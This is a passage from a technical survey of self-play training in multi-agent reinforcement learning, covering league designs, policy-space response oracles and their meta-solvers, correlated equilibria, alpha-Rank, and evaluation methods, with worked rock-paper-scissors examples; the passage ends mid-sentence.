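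Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't always favour a true best response. It could even discourage an exploiter from using a blind spot, because the target may wrongly assign a high value to a position it is losing. To limit such effects, they kept α at 0.01 in For Honor, where a win is worth 10 points. In Connect 4, an agent that relied entirely on the opponent's imperfect evaluation failed to learn.

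### Leagues with other aims

In several systems from 2026, "league" refers to a pool without exploiters. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) limits resource use by keeping one strong fixed opponent and at most eight past versions of the learner. When a ninth arrives, the curator removes the version that the learner beats most often. Easy opponents can move prioritised sampling away from maximin as they accumulate, and this rule prevents the accumulation. But the rule needs only five recorded games per opponent, and an agent with a true win rate of 80% wins five in a row about a third of the time, so the curator may discard an opponent that is still useful.

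*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75% of opponents from the learner's own history and the rest from 20 fixed policies. Four of these were trained only for fast laps and ignore other racers, while the other 16 come from different stages of a separate training run. The fixed policies broaden the mix of opponents by adding driving styles that the learner's past versions lack. But they never adapt to the learner, so they don't search for the opponent it would do worst against.

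*AlphaExploitem* (2026) moves further towards maximising expected utility. Its poker agent trains against a league of highly rated players, its own past versions and hand-made players with typical human flaws. The agent remembers earlier hands, so it can learn to recognise a weak opponent and win more from them than an equilibrium strategy would. This training is meant to make the agent better at exploiting others, whereas AlphaStar used exploiters to make its main agent harder to exploit.

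Outside zero-sum games, it is less clear what an exploiter should maximise. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) trains a rule for changing a player's policy during repeated games. In each of six rounds, the designers freeze the rule, train an exploiter to earn as much as possible against it, and then resume training with a mixture of exploiters among the opponents. In matching pennies, the exploiter's gains are the rule's losses, but in the prisoner's dilemma an exploiter may earn a high score through cooperation that benefits both players. The designers therefore choose the mixture by how little earlier versions of the rule earn against it, regardless of how much the exploiters earn.

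## Policy-space response oracles: choosing the concept openly

In the schemes described so far, designers chose a sampling rule, and the solution concept followed from it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) make the concept a separate component that designers can replace. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method. Each player starts with a single policy that acts at random, and the method then repeats four steps:

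1. Play the pool members against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Use a meta-solver to turn the table into a distribution over each player's policies.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that distribution.
4. Add the new policies to the pools.

The meta-solver therefore supplies the sampling rule, and the curator keeps every policy. The output is the pool together with a distribution over it.

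Several older methods correspond to particular meta-solvers, as Lanctot and colleagues point out.

| Distribution over the opponent's policies | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All weight on the newest finished policy | Iterated best response, or self-play against a frozen latest copy |
| All weight on the policy still in training | Independent reinforcement learning |
| Equal weight on every finished policy | Fictitious play |
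| Nash equilibrium of the table of results | Double oracle |

Only double oracle uses the table. The other three distributions depend only on when each policy joined the pool.

### Double oracle in weighted rock-paper-scissors

Suppose the pool contains only Rock. The best response is Paper, which joins the pool. Paper beats Rock, so the equilibrium between these two moves puts all its weight on Paper, and the next best response is Scissors. The pool now contains all three moves, and the solver returns the exact equilibrium: Rock 1/4, Paper 1/2, Scissors 1/4. No response gains against it, so the method stops after two best responses. Fictitious play still has an exploitability of about 0.10 after 101 best responses.

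Much of this difference comes from the output rule. With uniform weights, Scissors joins the pool at the fifth best-response step, and the pool then contains every move in the equilibrium. Fictitious play is slow after that because it can change the weights only by adding more copies of moves already in the pool. If the pool kept just one copy of each move, uniform weights would stay at 1/3 each, with an exploitability of 1/3.

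With exact best responses, double oracle reaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. If neither player can gain by deviating from the pool's equilibrium, that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise, the algorithm adds at least one new pure strategy to the pool, which can happen only finitely many times.

In the worst case, double oracle has to add every pure strategy. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, illustrate this with a longer cycle, in which each move beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with the rest. With seven moves, the only equilibrium plays all seven equally often, so double oracle can't reach it until every move is in the pool. (Their own example has six moves, but then playing every other move equally often is already an equilibrium.) Adding every pure strategy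 is infeasible in a large game, and in the board games that Rudolph and colleagues tested, PSRO usually stayed close to the maximum exploitability.

### Many players and partly shared interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, and pairing the two players' strategies from different equilibria gives another equilibrium. Neither property holds in general when there are more players or when the players' interests partly coincide.

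*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two drivers at a junction. Suppose a driver gets 1 for going alone, 0 for waiting and −10 for a crash. In two of the three Nash equilibria, one driver goes and the other waits. If each driver follows the equilibrium that favours them, they crash. In the third, each goes with probability 1/11. Both then wait 83% of the time and crash 0.8% of the time, and each averages zero, no better than always waiting.

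A designer who asks for "the Nash equilibrium" of such a game has therefore not specified a solution. The choice of equilibrium also affects training, because a best response to one equilibrium may do badly against another. Finding even one equilibrium is hard because the problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems believed to have no efficient general algorithm.

The table of results is a separate difficulty because it has Kⁿ combinations to test when each of n players has K policies. The three-player poker experiment in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2023) reached 125,000 combinations with 50 policies per player. A search that tested only the combinations it needed saved about 10%.

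### Correlated equilibrium

The drivers would do better with a traffic light. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution σ and privately tells each player their part. No player can gain by replacing a recommended action with another. If a is the recommendation to one player, a′ an alternative, b the actions of the others and G the player's payoff, the condition is

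Σ over b of σ(a, b) · [G(a′, b) − G(a, b)] ≤ 0, for every a and a′.

Flipping a fair coin to choose which driver is told to go and which is told to wait satisfies this. The driver told to wait would crash by going, and the driver told to go would lose a point by waiting. Each driver averages 1/2, and they never crash.

A coarse correlated equilibrium requires less. Players decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing a recommendation, so the condition compares following every recommendation with always playing a single action a′:

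Σ over a and b of σ(a, b) · [G(a′, b) − G(a, b)] ≤ 0, for every a′.

Weighted rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a coarse correlated equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium. Suppose the mediator always gives both players the same move, choosing Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each player averages zero and would still average zero by committing to any fixed move, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to play Rock knows the opponent will too, and would switch to Paper, so it is not a correlated equilibrium.

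Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. The conditions for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are linear in σ, so linear programming can find a solution even with many players. There are usually many solutions, so the designer needs a rule for choosing one. Maximising the players' total payoff can leave ties. Marris and colleagues propose maximising 1 − Σσ², a measure of how evenly σ spreads its probability, which always gives a unique solution.

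One version of PSRO uses a joint distribution over all players' policies. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player trains one response to the other players' part of the distribution. For a correlated equilibrium, each player trains a separate response for every policy the mediator might recommend. With exact best responses, both versions converge to their target equilibrium for the same reason double oracle does. In Trade Comm, a trading game in which two players share the same payoff, the solvers for coarse correlated equilibrium found the best possible result, while the traditional PSRO solvers performed poorly.

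Training a separate network for every policy takes a lot of compute as the number of policies grows. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) stores all the policies in one network, so that new ones can reuse skills such as movement and perception. A frozen copy of the network supplies the opponents in each round, because new learning would otherwise change the old policies too. The method converged to coarse correlated equilibria in several small games where exact checks were possible, and it also ran on simulated robots and capture-the-flag.

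A correlated solution is harder to deploy than a Nash strategy because the players need a shared signal and must agree on the distribution behind it. An agent playing among strangers has no such signal or agreement unless the environment supplies them, as a traffic light does.

### Alpha-Rank

Alpha-Rank avoids the problem of choosing among equilibria by always returning a single distribution. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) used it as a meta-solver in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*. Alpha-Rank builds a graph with one node for each combination of the players' strategies. An arrow leads from one node to another if a single player gains by switching strategy. A random walk follows the arrows, with a small probability of moving against them, and alpha-Rank weights each node by the long-run share of time the walk spends there. Most of the weight falls on groups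 of nodes that arrows lead into but not out of.

For two-player symmetric games, alpha-Rank can use a simpler graph with one node per strategy. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, the arrows run from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. If the walk almost always follows the arrows, alpha-Rank gives the three strategies equal weight whatever the stakes, as the cycle of best responses does. The Nash equilibrium depends on the stakes, so the two solution concepts differ even in this small game.

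Using alpha-Rank as the meta-solver doesn't guarantee that training finds the alpha-Rank solution. Muller and colleagues constructed a game in which strategy X beats each of four others by a tiny margin, while those four beat one another in cycles by larger margins. Alpha-Rank for the full game puts all its weight on X. But if PSRO starts from one of the other four, it adds the remaining three and then stops without adding X, because a strategy already in the pool has such a large win that it remains the best response.

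Muller and colleagues fixed this by changing the definition of a best response. Their learner searches for the strategy that beats the largest share of the mixture, regardless of the margin, and so finds X. A Nash meta-solver would also find X in this game with ordinary best responses. No pool member can gain against the pool's equilibrium mixture, so even X's tiny win is the best available. The type of best response used in training therefore has to suit the solution concept.

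In two-player poker, PSRO with alpha-Rank was competitive with the Nash version. In some poker games with three to five players, it converged faster than approximate Nash solvers.

### Training with one distribution and judging by another

PSRO uses a distribution over the pool to choose training opponents and a possibly different one to judge or deploy the finished pool. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, a designer could train with uniform weights and output the pool's Nash equilibrium. That output would be exact after five best responses, or after only two if the designer trained against the latest policy instead. Hernandez and colleagues found that training against the latest policy had the same advantage when they compared whole collections of saved policies.

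Confusing the two purposes can make a meta-solver look better than it is. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, give an example with three strategies. B beats A by 0.1, C beats A by 3, and B beats C by 2. Starting from A, both double oracle and fictitious play add C first. Their pools are now identical, but fictitious play's even mixture of A and C has an exploitability of 1.5, while double oracle's equilibrium, always C, has an exploitability of 2. Fictitious play therefore looks better if each method is judged by its own distribution. In the next round, double oracle adds B and reaches the full game's equilibrium. Fictitious play adds C again, and its exploitability falls to about 1.37 even though its pool contains no new strategy.

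Wang and colleagues therefore recommend judging all pools by the same solver. The most informative choice is the least exploitable mixture that a pool allows. Its exploitability, called population exploitability, is

min over σ of max over π of u(π, σ)

in a symmetric zero-sum game, where σ ranges over mixtures of pool members and π over all policies. Adding a policy can never increase this number, and it reaches zero exactly when the pool can form an equilibrium. It is expensive to calculate, because every candidate mixture needs its own best response from the full game.

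Wang and Wellman compared training distributions and found that aiming directly at the desired concept was often not the best choice. Their meta-solver starts from equal weights and gradually shifts weight towards policies that do better. It stops when no player could gain more than a set threshold by switching to another policy in the pool. A large threshold therefore keeps training close to fictitious play, while a threshold of zero aims at double oracle. In two-player Leduc poker, every threshold they tested beat double oracle, and intermediate values worked best.

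The pool of Rock and Paper shows why stopping early can help. The search starts from an even mixture, which has an exploitability of 1/2. Exploitability falls to 1/3 at Rock 1/3, Paper 2/3, then rises to 1 as the search ends at always Paper. The last part of the search improves play within the pool but makes it more vulnerable to Scissors. Wang and Wellman found the same pattern in Leduc poker, where the mixtures from stopping early had higher regret within the pool but lower regret in the full game.

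They also tested a three-item bargaining game, comparing the players' total payoff under five solution concepts, including Nash and two coarse correlated equilibria. Pools trained with early stopping did best under all five. Under one of the coarse correlated equilibria, these pools even did better than a pool trained directly on that equilibrium. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) likewise says that a regularised approach appears robust compared with other meta-solvers.

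### Choosing additions by their effect on the pool

Training against the pool's Nash equilibrium can make the output worse before it gets better. If double oracle starts from Paper in weighted rock-paper-scissors, it first adds Scissors, which beats Paper, and the pool's equilibrium is then to always play Scissors. Exploitability rises from 1 to 2, then falls to zero after double oracle adds Rock.

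The Anytime PSRO variant trains against the least exploitable mixture instead. For Paper and Scissors, that mixture is half of each, with an exploitability of 1/2, so the output improves immediately. But Rock and Scissors are equally good responses to it, and if the learner returns Scissors, the pool gains nothing new. In Wang and Wellman's tests, the least exploitable target was not the best for exploration. They suggest it may change too little between rounds to produce varied policies.

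Self-play PSRO, by McAleer and colleagues, adds two policies to the pool each round. The first is an ordinary best response. The second is the average, over the round, of the versions of another policy trained against the opponent's best response. This average can mix moves, so it can replace many deterministic policies. In the seven-move cycle, a policy that played all moves equally would solve the game at once. The method needs no extra games, but training the additional network takes more computation. In Leduc poker, it was less exploitable than both PSRO and Anytime PSRO from the first round.

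*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on meta-solvers that use only results from games within the pool. For any such solver, starting strategy and number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO either fails to reach an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. Those results contain no information about strategies outside the pool, so the rest of the game can be arranged to make each response as unhelpful as possible.

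Global PSRO instead trains responses to several different mixtures and estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding each one. It keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the response it trained to make that estimate. The next table gives the estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs. Every method used the same number of game steps.

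| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO with Nash | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with uniform weights | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| PSRO with alpha-Rank | 0.459 | 0.178 |
| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.366 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |

Projected replicator dynamics, Lanctot and colleagues' approximate Nash solver, gives every pool member a minimum probability so that responses don't overfit to the equilibrium. It did worst here but eventually beat double oracle in Wang, Ma and Wellman's Leduc experiments, so a solver's ranking depends on the game. Alpha-Rank and uniform weights were ahead of Nash early on, even though success was measured by closeness to a Nash equilibrium. By the end, alpha-Rank, Nash and Anytime PSRO were too close to separate with four runs.

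Global PSRO also stores its policies in shared networks, which could explain part of its lead, but the best of the other shared-network methods finished at 0.132. In smaller games, choosing among the same candidates at random removed much of the benefit, which suggests that the selection step matters most.

### Searching for meta-solvers automatically

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) automated the design of meta-solvers using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The program had separate solvers for training and evaluation, and its score was the final exploitability in four small games.

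The search produced different solvers for training and evaluation. The training solver included a bonus for variety and returned an average of the distributions it had passed through, while the evaluation solver had no such bonus and returned the last distribution. Li and colleagues then tried each solver in the other's role in 18 games, the original four and 14 others, and averaged the middle half of the results on a logarithmic scale. Using the evaluation solver for training made exploitability about 3.6 times as high, while using the training solver for evaluation lowered it by about 10%.

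The language model's separate evaluation solver was therefore unnecessary, but the choice of training solver mattered a lot. Li and colleagues replaced both with one simpler solver that gives weight to policies with above-average payoffs and averages those weights over time. On the 14 games not used in the search, its exploitability was about 13% lower than the original pair's. It also beat established solvers on randomly generated games with three to five players.

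These results come from a single run of the search, and all the tests used exact best responses. The 18 games have fewer than 350,000 distinct situations each, so it is still unknown whether the new solvers would keep their advantage when neural networks have to learn the responses.

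## The sampling rules compared

The solution concept in each row below depends on the whole training procedure: the pool, the weights, the update rule and the output rule.

| Case | Pool | Weights on opponents | Output | Concept approximated | Conditions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Every past best response | Equal | Average of the pool | Nash equilibrium | Two-player zero-sum game, accurate best responses | Very slow convergence |
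| Fictitious self-play, newest version deployed | Saved versions | Equal | Latest policy | Maximum expected utility against the agent's own history | Training keeps up with the growing pool | Exploitable latest policy, games wasted on weak opponents |
| Latest copy, no regularisation | Current policy | All on the latest copy | Latest policy | Nash equilibrium, if training settles | Few cycles in the game | Cycling and forgetting |
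| Latest copy, fixed reference | Current policy | All on the latest copy | Latest policy | Quantal response equilibrium | Small steps, strong enough pull | Remaining exploitability set by the temperature |
| Latest copy, moving reference or fading pull | Current policy | All on the latest copy | Latest policy or averaged weights | Nash equilibrium | A well-chosen schedule; no general proof | Pull fades too early, or the reference goes stale |
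| OpenAI Five | Current and saved versions | 80% latest copy, 20% mostly hard past versions | Latest policy | Equilibrium with itself, plus some maximin over its past | Enough games to find the hardest versions | Strategies the agent never played |
| Prioritised sampling | Saved versions | Failure rate to the power p | Latest policy | Between average and maximin over the pool, depending on p | Accurate win rates, wins of equal value | Easy opponents dilute the hard ones |
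| AlphaStar's league | Main agents, exploiters, past versions of both | 35% current main agents, 65% past players | Latest main agent | Maximin over strategies that exploiters can find | Exploiters keep up with the main agents | Weaknesses that exploiters miss |
| PSRO | Every trained response | Chosen by the meta-solver | Mixture over the pool | The concept built into the solver, such as Nash | Accurate best responses of a suitable type | Too many policies needed |
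| AlphaExploitem | Strong players, past versions, deliberately flawed players | Roughly equal shares | Latest policy, with memory of earlier hands | Maximum expected utility over the chosen opponents | Future opponents resemble the pool | Opponents who change their style |

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents fictitious self-play and prioritised self-play as successive fixes to training against the agent's latest copy, but each fix also changes which policies count as good.

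### Same opponents, different concepts

The three latest-copy rows have the same opponent pool and sampling weights but different solution concepts. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, exact best responses to the latest copy cycle forever, while a regularised learner can settle on a mixed policy. The two fictitious-play rows differ mainly in their output. Fictitious play, PSRO with a Nash solver and latest-copy training with a moving reference are all meant to find a Nash equilibrium, although their agents face very different opponents.

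The choice of training opponent and the choice of strategy to evaluate can easily change together. In the pseudo-code in *Reinforcement Learning*, one set of weights determines both the next training opponent and the strategy whose exploitability the procedure reports, so changing the weights to alter the opponent also changes the strategy being evaluated.

Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, varied the opponent and the regularisation separately in a zero-sum version of the Coin Game, a two-player game. PPO agents trained against either their latest copy or an average of their past policies. For regularisation, they had no reference policy, a fixed one, a periodic snapshot or a running average. Savcı then froze each agent and trained a new opponent against it. The table gives that opponent's average score over ten runs, so a lower score means the agent was harder to exploit.

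| Training opponent | No reference | Fixed reference | Snapshot | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest copy | −1.7 | 7.8 | −11.1 | −11.9 |
| Average policy | 0.0 | not tested | −12.3 | −11.3 |

Changing the reference moved the score by up to 20 points when the opponent was the latest copy, while changing the opponent and keeping the same reference moved it by less than 2. The regularisation mattered more here, but the scores aren't true exploitabilities. A perfect opponent could at least break even by copying the agent, so a score of −11 means the new opponents were far from perfect.

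The benefit also depended on the game. In Connect Four, new opponents won 79% of games against agents trained on their latest copy without a reference, and 44% against agents with a snapshot reference. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, they won 25% without the reference and 52% with it, so regularisation made the agents easier to exploit. Savcı explains that plain self-play was already improving steadily in Animal Shogi, without cycling, and the pull towards the reference only slowed that improvement.

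A moving reference can also become outdated if it is replaced too rarely. When Savcı replaced the snapshot every 100 updates, none of 40 Coin Game runs produced an agent that a new opponent could beat on average. With 800 updates between snapshots, 55% of runs did.

In Big 2, too, the update rule mattered at least as much as the opponents. Patwa's PPO agents, each trained against its latest copy, won 37.1% of games against the rule-based player Smart without an entropy bonus, 43.5% with a coefficient of 0.05, and 39.7% with 0.1. Adding saved versions to the opponent pool changed the result by 2.9 points. These are single runs, so only the largest difference deserves much weight.

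### A controlled test in a fighting game

In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr compared four training methods in Footsies, a fighting game reduced to movement, blocking and a few attacks. Each kind of move has a counter, which produces cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. Actions take effect after eight frames, about an eighth of a second, so players must partly predict the opponent's moves.

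Two of the methods were ordinary PPO against the latest copy, one with a constant entropy bonus and one with a bonus that started higher and fell to zero. The third, EMAgnet, pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own weights. Agents trained with the fourth, prioritised sampling, played 80% of their games against the latest copy and the rest against up to 16 saved versions, weighted by the square root of the agent's failure rate. Every method had five runs of 25 million steps.

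Square-root weighting mildly favors opponents that the agent beats less often. An opponent it beats half the time is about 2.2 times as likely to be picked as one it beats 90% of the time. With an exponent of 2, it would be 25 times as likely. The past-opponent part of the objective is therefore closer to an average than to maximin.

The prioritised agents used the same learning rate and falling entropy bonus as one of the PPO variants, so comparing those two comes closest to isolating the effect of the sampling rule. EMAgnet's learning rate started ten times higher, which may partly explain its results.

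Prioritised sampling came out ahead of all three other methods in direct matches of 2,400 games per pair, and EMAgnet beat both PPO variants. To estimate exploitability, McDonald and colleagues then trained three new PPO opponents against each finished policy, or 15 per method. The opponents trained against EMAgnet earned the most. Prioritised sampling was significantly harder to beat than EMAgnet, but did not differ significantly from either PPO variant.

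In the Footsies test, EMAgnet won most of its direct matches but was the most exploited method. In Maidment and colleagues' small games, it was usually less exploitable than its rivals. The output rule may explain part of this difference. The averaged weights were never more exploitable than the latest policy in the small games, but the Footsies test used each policy's final checkpoint.

All four methods won roughly 85% to 95% of games against an opponent that acted at random. Against an opponent that never attacked, however, they became less likely to start a fight as training went on, and many games timed out in a draw. A draw is worth zero, which is also the value of the game, so an agent whose only objective is to avoid being exploited has no incentive to attack. A game designer who wants an entertaining opponent, or one that reliably beats beginners, would want a different solution concept.

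### What a trained best response can show

A trained opponent's winnings against a policy, like those of AlphaStar's exploiters, are only a lower bound on that policy's exploitability. Two such bounds can't establish which policy is more exploitable, because each can fall short of the true value by a different amount.

In Footsies, the directional special attack requires holding the attack button for 15 consecutive decisions and then releasing it while pressing a direction. Random play produces this sequence about once in 100,000 attempts, and the trained agents almost never used it. The new opponents also learned with ordinary PPO, so they probably missed it too. A human who knows the move might find weaknesses that did not show up in the test.

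The results are also uncertain because the 15 opponents for each method faced only five independently trained policies. The comparison could easily have missed a real difference between prioritised sampling and PPO. McDonald and colleagues tuned the methods only lightly and make no definitive claim about which is better.

Even exact exploitability does not measure how hard an agent is to exploit, which matters in practice. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) suggests also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it can exploit the agent. This would distinguish an agent that loses to a simple trick from one that loses only to a strategy that takes weeks to learn.

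### Every evaluation has its own concept

Direct matches measure an agent's expected utility against only a few opponents, so they can rank agents differently than exploitability does. *NashDreamer*, whose agents practise partly in a learned simulation of the game, compared five versions of regularised self-play in Battleship on a 5×5 board. The version that beat each of the others, in 57% to 68% of games, was the second most exploitable, at 1.17. The version that lost to all four others was less exploitable, at 1.02. In 13-card Goofspiel, two methods performed almost equally in direct play, but new opponents gained 0.17 against one and 0.36 against the other. These exploitabilities are also estimates from trained opponents.

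The next table lists common evaluations and the opponents that determine the result.

| Evaluation | Opponents that determine the result | Implied concept |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | Those on the list, usually with equal weight | Expected utility |
| Elo rating | Those that the agent happened to play | Roughly expected utility |
| Lowest win rate against past versions | The hardest version | Maximin over the agent's own past |
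| Nash averaging | An equilibrium mixture of the agents under evaluation | Expected utility against that mixture |
| Trained best response | The strongest opponent that training finds | Lower bound on exploitability |

Elo gives each agent a single rating r and predicts that A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). This assumes that the agents can be ranked. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the three pure strategies get the same rating if each pair plays the same number of games, so Elo predicts even odds for every pairing, although one side always wins. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) describes Elo as having no predictive power in such games.

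Ratings also depend on which other agents are evaluated, just as listing Paper three times changed which policy had the best average. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the Elo ratings of fixed agents could vary significantly when the set of evaluated agents changed.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposed Nash averaging to remove this dependence on duplicates. It rates each agent by its average payoff against an equilibrium mixture of the agents being evaluated. If there are several equilibrium mixtures, it uses the most evenly spread one. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) compares this method with the plain average, which weights every opponent equally. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, the plain average ranks Rock first, but Nash averaging rates all three moves zero, however many copies of each are in the pool.

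Designers must also decide whether the size of a win matters. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) contrasts Nash averaging, which can count one win by 10 points for more than seven wins by 1, with a voting method that uses only the order of results. It notes that the two methods target different solution concepts. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, counting only wins and losses would make the equilibrium uniform.

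Testing against a very easy opponent may not reveal differences between the sampling rules. In *Syllabus*, Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) compared latest-copy, uniform and prioritised sampling in the two-player game LaserTag and found no difference in win rate against a random opponent. They suggest that longer training might be needed, since they saved a copy only every 800 updates in a run of 4,000 and the pools stayed tiny. The choice of test probably mattered too, because most competent policies beat a random player, even those that have forgotten how to counter an older strategy.

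### A pool that includes weak players on purpose

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren added hand-made opponents to the training pool of the poker agent *AlphaExploitem* so that it would learn to exploit weak players. One of these opponents almost always raises, for example, and another almost always folds. The agent remembers earlier hands, which lets it adjust to each opponent.

A small example shows why memory changes the solution. Suppose an opponent in weighted rock-paper-scissors picks Rock or Scissors with equal probability, then plays that move every round. Without memory, the best policy is to always play Rock, which averages 1 point a round. An agent with memory also opens with Rock. If it wins, it keeps playing Rock for 2 points a round, and if it draws, it switches to Paper for 1 point a round. From the second round on, it averages 1.5 points a round.

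The agent played two small games, Leduc Hold'em and three-card Kuhn poker, against the flawed players from training and against new ones. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The top row is the average for a best response to each player, which knows that player's strategy in advance.

| Policy | Leduc, training players | Leduc, new players | Kuhn, training players | Kuhn, new players |
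|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to each player | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| AlphaExploitem without access to earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In both games, AlphaExploitem won at least twice as much as the equilibrium strategy, but most of that advantage disappeared when it had no access to earlier hands. It also won less against players it had not trained against. In Kuhn poker, it won about 94% of the possible amount from its training opponents and about half from new ones. In Leduc, the share fell from 72% to 60%.

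Murgoci and colleagues also tested the agent against a computed equilibrium strategy, and in Leduc it nearly broke even. This is weak evidence about exploitability, because a player who always chooses Scissors also breaks even against the equilibrium mixture in weighted rock-paper-scissors.

Memory can be a weakness if an opponent can exploit how the agent uses it. In the example above, an opponent could open with Rock, wait for the agent to switch to Paper, and then play Scissors, winning a point each round until the agent switched again. None of the hand-made players adapts to what the agent does. One of the new Kuhn players switches between two styles, but it does so every 50 hands regardless of how the agent plays.

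## What objective can be attributed to the trained agent

A training scheme can approximate a solution concept without producing an agent that has this concept as its aim. An aim here means an outcome whose pursuit would explain the agent's choices in many situations, including ones it never met in training. At least four descriptions of a self-play agent are possible:

- It aims to win, whoever the opponent is. Such an agent should adjust to an unfamiliar opponent as it learns how they play.
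- It aims to win on average against a certain population. It should accept losses to rare opponents in return for larger gains against common ones, and its results may get much worse when the population changes.
- It aims to be unexploitable. It should pass up any gain that would put its guarantee at risk.
- It has no single aim, and its policy is a record of the responses that training reinforced. It should do well in situations like those in training, while its play elsewhere depends on accidents of its history.

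The next table shows what each kind of agent would earn per round in weighted rock-paper-scissors over a long series against an opponent who always makes the same move. The agent that aims for a good average expects a new opponent every round, equally likely to play Rock, Paper or Scissors, so it always plays Rock. The agent without an aim last trained against Paper, so it always plays Scissors.

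| Description of the agent | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to win | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Aims for a good average | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Aims to be unexploitable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Record of past responses | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Testing against one opponent is not enough to tell these agents apart. Against Scissors, an agent that aims to win and one that aims for a good average get the same score, while an unexploitable agent and one that only repeats what it learned last get the same lower score.

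### Whether training raises a fixed quantity

A quantity that training always raises is a natural candidate for the agent's objective. When the opponents come from a fixed mixture q, the average payoff, Σ q(b) · u(π, b), is such a quantity. Small steps along the exact gradient raise it until no small change of policy improves it.

Hernandez and colleagues note that a growing pool makes the distribution over the agent's learning problems non-stationary. An agent's worst result can then drop even if its policy stays the same. This happened to the maximin policy against Rock and Paper when the pool grew to include Scissors.

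Self-play against the latest copy may not increase any fixed quantity. Let A be the payoff matrix for pure strategies, where a_ij is what strategy i earns against strategy j. In a symmetric zero-sum game, A is antisymmetric (a_ij = −a_ji). For weighted rock-paper-scissors, with the moves ordered Rock, Paper, Scissors, the rows of A are (0, −1, 2), (1, 0, −1) and (−2, 1, 0).

When a policy x, a list of move probabilities, plays against its copy, the moves earn Ax, and the gradient step follows g(x) = Ax. A potential function φ would have g(x) as its gradient at every x. The second derivatives of φ don't depend on the order of differentiation, so ∂g_i/∂x_j, which is a_ij, would have to equal ∂g_j/∂x_i, which is a_ji. Since a_ji = −a_ij, they can be equal only if both are zero.

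This condition is slightly too strict, because probabilities must sum to 1 and a learner can only shift probability from one move to another. With that restriction, a potential function exists exactly when

a_ij + a_jk + a_ki = 0

for every three strategies i, j and k. Going from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back gives −1 − 1 − 2 = −4, so weighted rock-paper-scissors has no potential function.

With infinitely small steps, a policy near the equilibrium circles it and returns to its starting point. Any quantity that depends only on the policy must then return to its starting value too, so no such quantity can increase throughout the cycle. With finite steps, the policy spirals outwards and its distance from the equilibrium increases at every step, but that distance is not a plausible objective to attribute to the agent.

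Fictitious play behaves better in a continuous-time version, in which players adjust without pause instead of once a round. Suppose two identical players in a symmetric zero-sum game have average policy x at time t, and b is the best response to x. Playing b moves the average at the rate (b − x)/t. The exploitability of the average is V = u(b, x), and while b stays the same it changes at the rate

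dV/dt = [u(b, b) − u(b, x)]/t = −V/t,

because a policy earns zero against itself. Players switch responses only when two of them tie, so V never jumps. It therefore falls in proportion to 1/t, halving each time the length of play doubles.

That result is about the average policy, so a designer who deploys the average can identify a quantity that training steadily improved. The result does not support the same claim about the newest response.

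Regularisation can also make a quantity fall during training. In the ordinary rock-paper-scissors example, strong enough regularisation shrinks the distance from equilibrium at every step. This shows where training leads, but not that the trained agent calculates the distance or would try to reduce it in a new situation.

### The transitive part and the cyclic part

The condition for a potential function also divides a game into a part that a rating can describe and a part that it can't. Balduzzi and colleagues used this division in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) to assess agents, and in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) to study training. For n strategies, let r_i be strategy i's average payoff against all of them. Every payoff then splits into

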